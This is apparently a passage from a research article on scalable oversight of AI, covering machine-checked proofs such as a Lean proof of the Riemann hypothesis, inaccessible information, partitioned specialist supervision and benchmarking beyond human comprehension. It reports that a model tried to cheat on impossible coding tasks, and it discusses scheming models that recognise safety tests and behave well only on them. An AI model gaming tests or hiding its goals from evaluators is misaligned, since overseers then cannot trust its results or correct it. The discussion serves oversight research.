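The measured difference between two methods is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With *e* at 16%, a 20-point lead shrinks to 13.6 points, but the better method still scores higher. A set with the wrong mix of items can reverse the ranking, as in the table above, so Rein is right that validity matters more. But this does not justify using a trivia-heavy set, because its validity for oversight is in doubt.

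The calculation also assumes that an error in the answer key affects every method equally. Yeadon and colleagues' swapped answers show how this assumption can fail. If a method gives judges the official answer and the AI has made the same mistake as the key, the judges will tend to approve the AI's reasoning, and their approval will count as a success.

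## Which kind of gap will future overseers face?

Choosing a question set for oversight research means guessing what future overseers will find difficult. They may know every fact in an AI's argument but fail to follow the reasoning, or they may lack facts that only the AI has. They may also face questions that have no answer key and on which competent people disagree, such as whether a new model is safe to release. Events in 2026 are most relevant to the first two possibilities.

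### Arguments too long to follow

One reason to expect a reasoning gap is that published facts are now easy to get. An overseer can search for an exception to the genetic code, or ask an older model that has earned some trust. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested, so models like these could serve as reference works for people overseeing their successors. It is harder to get help with long inferences. An older model may be unable to follow the argument, and because of the obfuscated arguments problem, even an equally strong opposing model in a debate may be unable to find the bad step.

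In November 2026, mathematicians faced an extreme case when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had made the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

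The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematics declared full confidence in the proof within a day, because a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic and a program called a kernel checks each one. Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much labor to be a general answer to the reasoning gap. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

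A program's check can still mislead, so the volunteers worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier. The answers below come from *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

| What might be wrong | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
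| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file |
| The code proves some other theorem | Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it to the theorem in Alpöge's code |
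| The kernel accepts a false proof | Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted the proof |

The fourth worry proved justified in July 2026, when Lean accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, is false. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case where an independent checker had caught such an error after a kernel missed it.

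Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent with set theory. A second version, in another programming language, guards against faults in the software that runs the first. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But an error in the Riemann proof would have had to get past all of these programs and the third-party checkers, so it is reasonable to treat the steps of the proof as settled.

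### What a checked proof leaves to people

Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post in which Buzzard set out the four questions, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Spotting the mistake is recall-bound for a reader who doesn't know Lean's convention, because most people would see the problem once told about the zero.

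Other statements are much harder to read. Axiom's AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that the system proved it.

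That evidence doesn't rule out every mistake. A wrong definition will often make a theorem false, and then no proof will go through. But a mistake can also make a theorem weaker and therefore easier to prove. For example, a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only exponents divisible by four would be true, and Fermat's own methods would be enough to prove it.

Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but an overseer who heard only that "the paper comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. In the Riemann case, the communities certified the ordinary hypothesis, while Torres describes Alpöge's proof as one of the generalized hypothesis. The certificate doesn't cover the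 generalized version, which makes a similar assertion about a larger family of functions.

Software shows the same division of labor. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, far too many for people to review. The researchers converted existing fuzz tests, which run a program on varied inputs to see whether it crashes, into formal statements that the program would not crash on any input up to a size limit. This meant they didn't have to invent a specification for each library. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

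The guarantees cover only 239 ways of running the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). "Doesn't crash" is also an unusually easy property to state. A program that ignored its input and exited normally would satisfy it, unless the original test also checked the output. Before anyone can prove that a library does what its users want, someone has to write down what they want. Most software has no published standard that does this, but one existed for a file-compression routine in the Linux kernel, and Claude proved that the code conforms to it.

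The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being can claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. It also wrote that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, but the Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification about three hours later. The certification undercut the claim about certainty, but the objection about understanding still holds. An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the certificate without understanding the proof, but the certificate doesn't help an overseer decide whether the proof's ideas would work on a different problem.

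Machine checking closes the reasoning gap where people can state exactly what they want proved. Elsewhere, long arguments are still a problem, though critics can help with some of them. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that was meant to prove the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. One confirmed error is enough to show that a proof like this fails as it stands, but the readers would have learned much less from finding no errors.

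In a question set for this position, judges would get every relevant fact and the correct final answer, then look for the first false step in a long informal argument. The solutions with marked errors from Recchia and colleagues and from Yeadon and colleagues are a start, but the arguments would need to be much longer. In a second set, judges could compare theorems in ordinary language with formal versions, some of them subtly wrong, and decide which pairs match. Obscure exam questions with one-line answers would not test either skill.

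### Facts that only the AI has

The Riemann proof is difficult because it is long and requires broad knowledge. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few specialists know all of that, so a reader would lack some of the necessary facts as well as time.

The knowledge an overseer lacks on a recall-bound question is at least published. Paul Christiano's 2020 essay *Inaccessible Information* describes a harder case. Developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next and check its predictions against what she says. To predict well, the model may need some internal picture of what Alice is thinking. If the developers then ask it what she is thinking, they have no comparable way to check the answer. They can reward answers that fit all the evidence they have, but the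 model might learn to give answers that fit the evidence whether or not they are true.

Such a question is recall-bound for the overseer, but only the system the overseer is trying to check can supply the missing fact. Trusted search doesn't help because no page contains that fact. The question about a hummingbird's tail is different because somebody once dissected the bird and wrote down what they saw.

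A dispute over an Anthropic discovery shows how people can misjudge an AI's work when they don't know an unpublished fact. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

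A reviewer who had read every published paper on CRISPR could still have been wrong about whether the finding was new, while one sentence from Copenhagen would have changed that reviewer's judgment. It is even harder for an outsider to determine whether Claude's earlier conversations influenced the result. *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, but only Anthropic's own records could confirm this.

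The case supports the second position only in part. Most reviewers had no access to the crucial fact, but a group of people knew it and spoke up. Christiano worries about facts that no person knows. The new system's function is closer to that kind of fact, since nobody knew it as of early October. But if an AI proposed a function, biologists would not have to take its word for it. They could test the proposal in a laboratory, though that would be slow and expensive.

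### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes a group of people has the necessary knowledge, but no one person has all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure an AI's accuracy in this situation. Suppose a model has to choose among four diseases, each from a different branch of medicine, and no available doctor can name the right one. A cardiologist may still be able to rule out the heart disease.

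For each patient, the researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask only whether the answer is the disease in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the right answer, and a no rules out one option. The method doesn't require an answer key or specialists who see the whole problem.

The noes are enough to estimate how often the model is right. Let *A* be its accuracy and *K* the number of options. A right answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong answer matches it one time in *K* − 1, because the random choice of specialist makes each wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. The share of cases in which the model avoids the ruled-out option is therefore

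*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If the model avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

This method needs a larger sample. To match the precision of 100 fully answered questions, researchers need 100 × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) noes, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about 386 noes with four options and 1,243 with ten. Yin and colleagues report that the method gave accurate estimates on medical and financial question sets, and that they could also use the estimates to help improve an AI system.

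The method has limits as a form of oversight. It estimates average accuracy and can't show whether any single diagnosis is correct. It also magnifies the specialists' errors. With four options, an error of one point in *q* shifts the estimated accuracy by three points. The method also needs a complete list of options, each within one specialist's field. If a patient is ill because a heart drug is interacting with a cancer drug, the cardiologist and the oncologist might both say no.

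It would not have settled the CRISPR dispute either. If Anthropic had asked randomly chosen laboratories whether they already had the finding, nearly all could have truthfully said no, but only Copenhagen's answer mattered to the dispute.

Experiments on this kind of gap need facts that the AI has and the judge can't look up. Most obscure exam questions don't qualify, because their answers are in print somewhere. According to the proxy argument, the hidden-text experiments are a doubtful guide to supervising reasoning, but they fit this gap well if the judge gets no verified quotations. Nobody could provide such quotations for a fact that exists only inside a model. Unpublished laboratory results would be more realistic. Experimenters could give them to the AI, keep them from the judge, and score the judge against them.

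### Questions without an agreed answer

Both positions assume that an overseer with enough facts and patience would recognize the right answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt this for some of the most important tasks. They place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts can agree on whether it has been done, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, are still easy to supervise. The dangerous ones are those where human judgment is systematically wrong.

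Their main example is deciding whether a new AI model is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. Developers can't safely test this by putting a powerful model where it could do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal activity, and judge how much it proves.

Combining the evidence from several tests is itself a fuzzy task. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. Now suppose 5% of scheming models can recognize all three tests and behave well on every one. For each test's overall miss rate to stay at 10%, it must miss about 5.3% of the others. About 5% of scheming models now get past all three tests, 50 times as many as before, and no single test's record would show the difference. The arithmetic is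 easy, but it is hard to judge how likely the tests are to share a weakness, and overseers can't look up the answer.

People make such misjudgments even without AI. Bowkis and colleagues point to the luminiferous ether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Later experiments exposed the mistake, and physicists corrected it. With a scheming model, the first clear sign of a mistake might come after the model's release.

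Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make errors that are harder to spot than those of human researchers. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it.

So far, this position rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors from current models that are often blatant, and they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Their position also overlaps with the others. They are concerned partly because AI systems may produce arguments that people can't follow. Whether a model is scheming also has a true answer, even if experts disagree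 about it, so it could count as inaccessible information.

### When nobody can tell why a problem is hard

To choose between the three positions, someone has to work out why people fail at a task, which may be impossible at the limit of human understanding. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer reliably write test questions for leading models or check the answers. One sign of this regime is that people can't tell a hard problem from an ambiguous or faulty one.

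A physicist who can solve the resistor-cube question can tell that it is well posed. Someone who can't solve it sees only that several models give different answers, and can't tell whether they disagree because the inference is long, because they lack a fact, or because the question leaves a term undefined.

The tests for recall-bound and reasoning-bound difficulty also fail on problems that nobody understands. An experimenter can't supply every relevant fact without knowing which facts are relevant, and can't tell whether more time helped without a trusted answer to score against.

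Marro and colleagues partly avoid this by asking people to check only specific objections. In their protocol, AI models write questions, answer one another's, and look for errors. A critic might offer a counterexample to one step, or show that a question has two readings with different answers. The protocol keeps a question only if its author's answer survives criticism from every other model. An answer counts as correct if no critic can convincingly show that it is wrong.

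They tried this with eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. Panels of models settled the objections they agreed on, and people with advanced degrees ruled on the rest. The resulting rankings correlated well with scores on established mathematics competitions. The rankings hardly changed when a weak model such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges, which suggests that a judge can assess a specific objection without being able to solve the problem.

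This shows which questions are hard, but not why. Marro and colleagues estimate a strength *β* for each answering model and a difficulty *θ* for each question, and take the probability of a successful answer to be

1/(1 + e^−(*β* − *θ*)).

A model whose strength equals a question's difficulty, *θ*, succeeds half the time, and a model one unit stronger succeeds 73% of the time. But a question about a forgotten theorem can have the same *θ* as one that needs a very long derivation. An answer that survives criticism is also ambiguous, because the question may have been easy or the critics may have missed an error.

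The protocol also depends on someone being able to point to specific errors. Marro and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason, and leave open whether the approach would work for ethical reasoning or policy analysis. A verdict that a model is safe may be wrong because evaluators were too confident in tests that share a weakness, even if no single step in their reasoning is false.

A question set with an ordinary answer key cannot test judgment on matters where experts have no agreed answer. Researchers could come closer by using questions that have since been settled. For example, judges might read old psychology experiments with an AI's help and estimate how likely each result was to replicate. Researchers could also build artificial sets of evidence with a known shared flaw, like the three tests above, and see whether judges allow for it. In both cases somebody eventually learns the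 answer, so a method that did well would still be unproven on questions where nobody does.
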